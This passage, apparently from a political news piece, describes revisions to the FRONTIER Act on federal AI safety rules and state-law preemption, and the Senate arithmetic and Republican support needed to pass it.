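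Trahan was also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which now contains the safety rules from her draft with Obernolte. The new version would block only state AI laws less strict than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the number usually needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump can veto whatever passes, so they will need Republican votes. Hawley has already given Republicans reasons to support liability without giving up on regulation.
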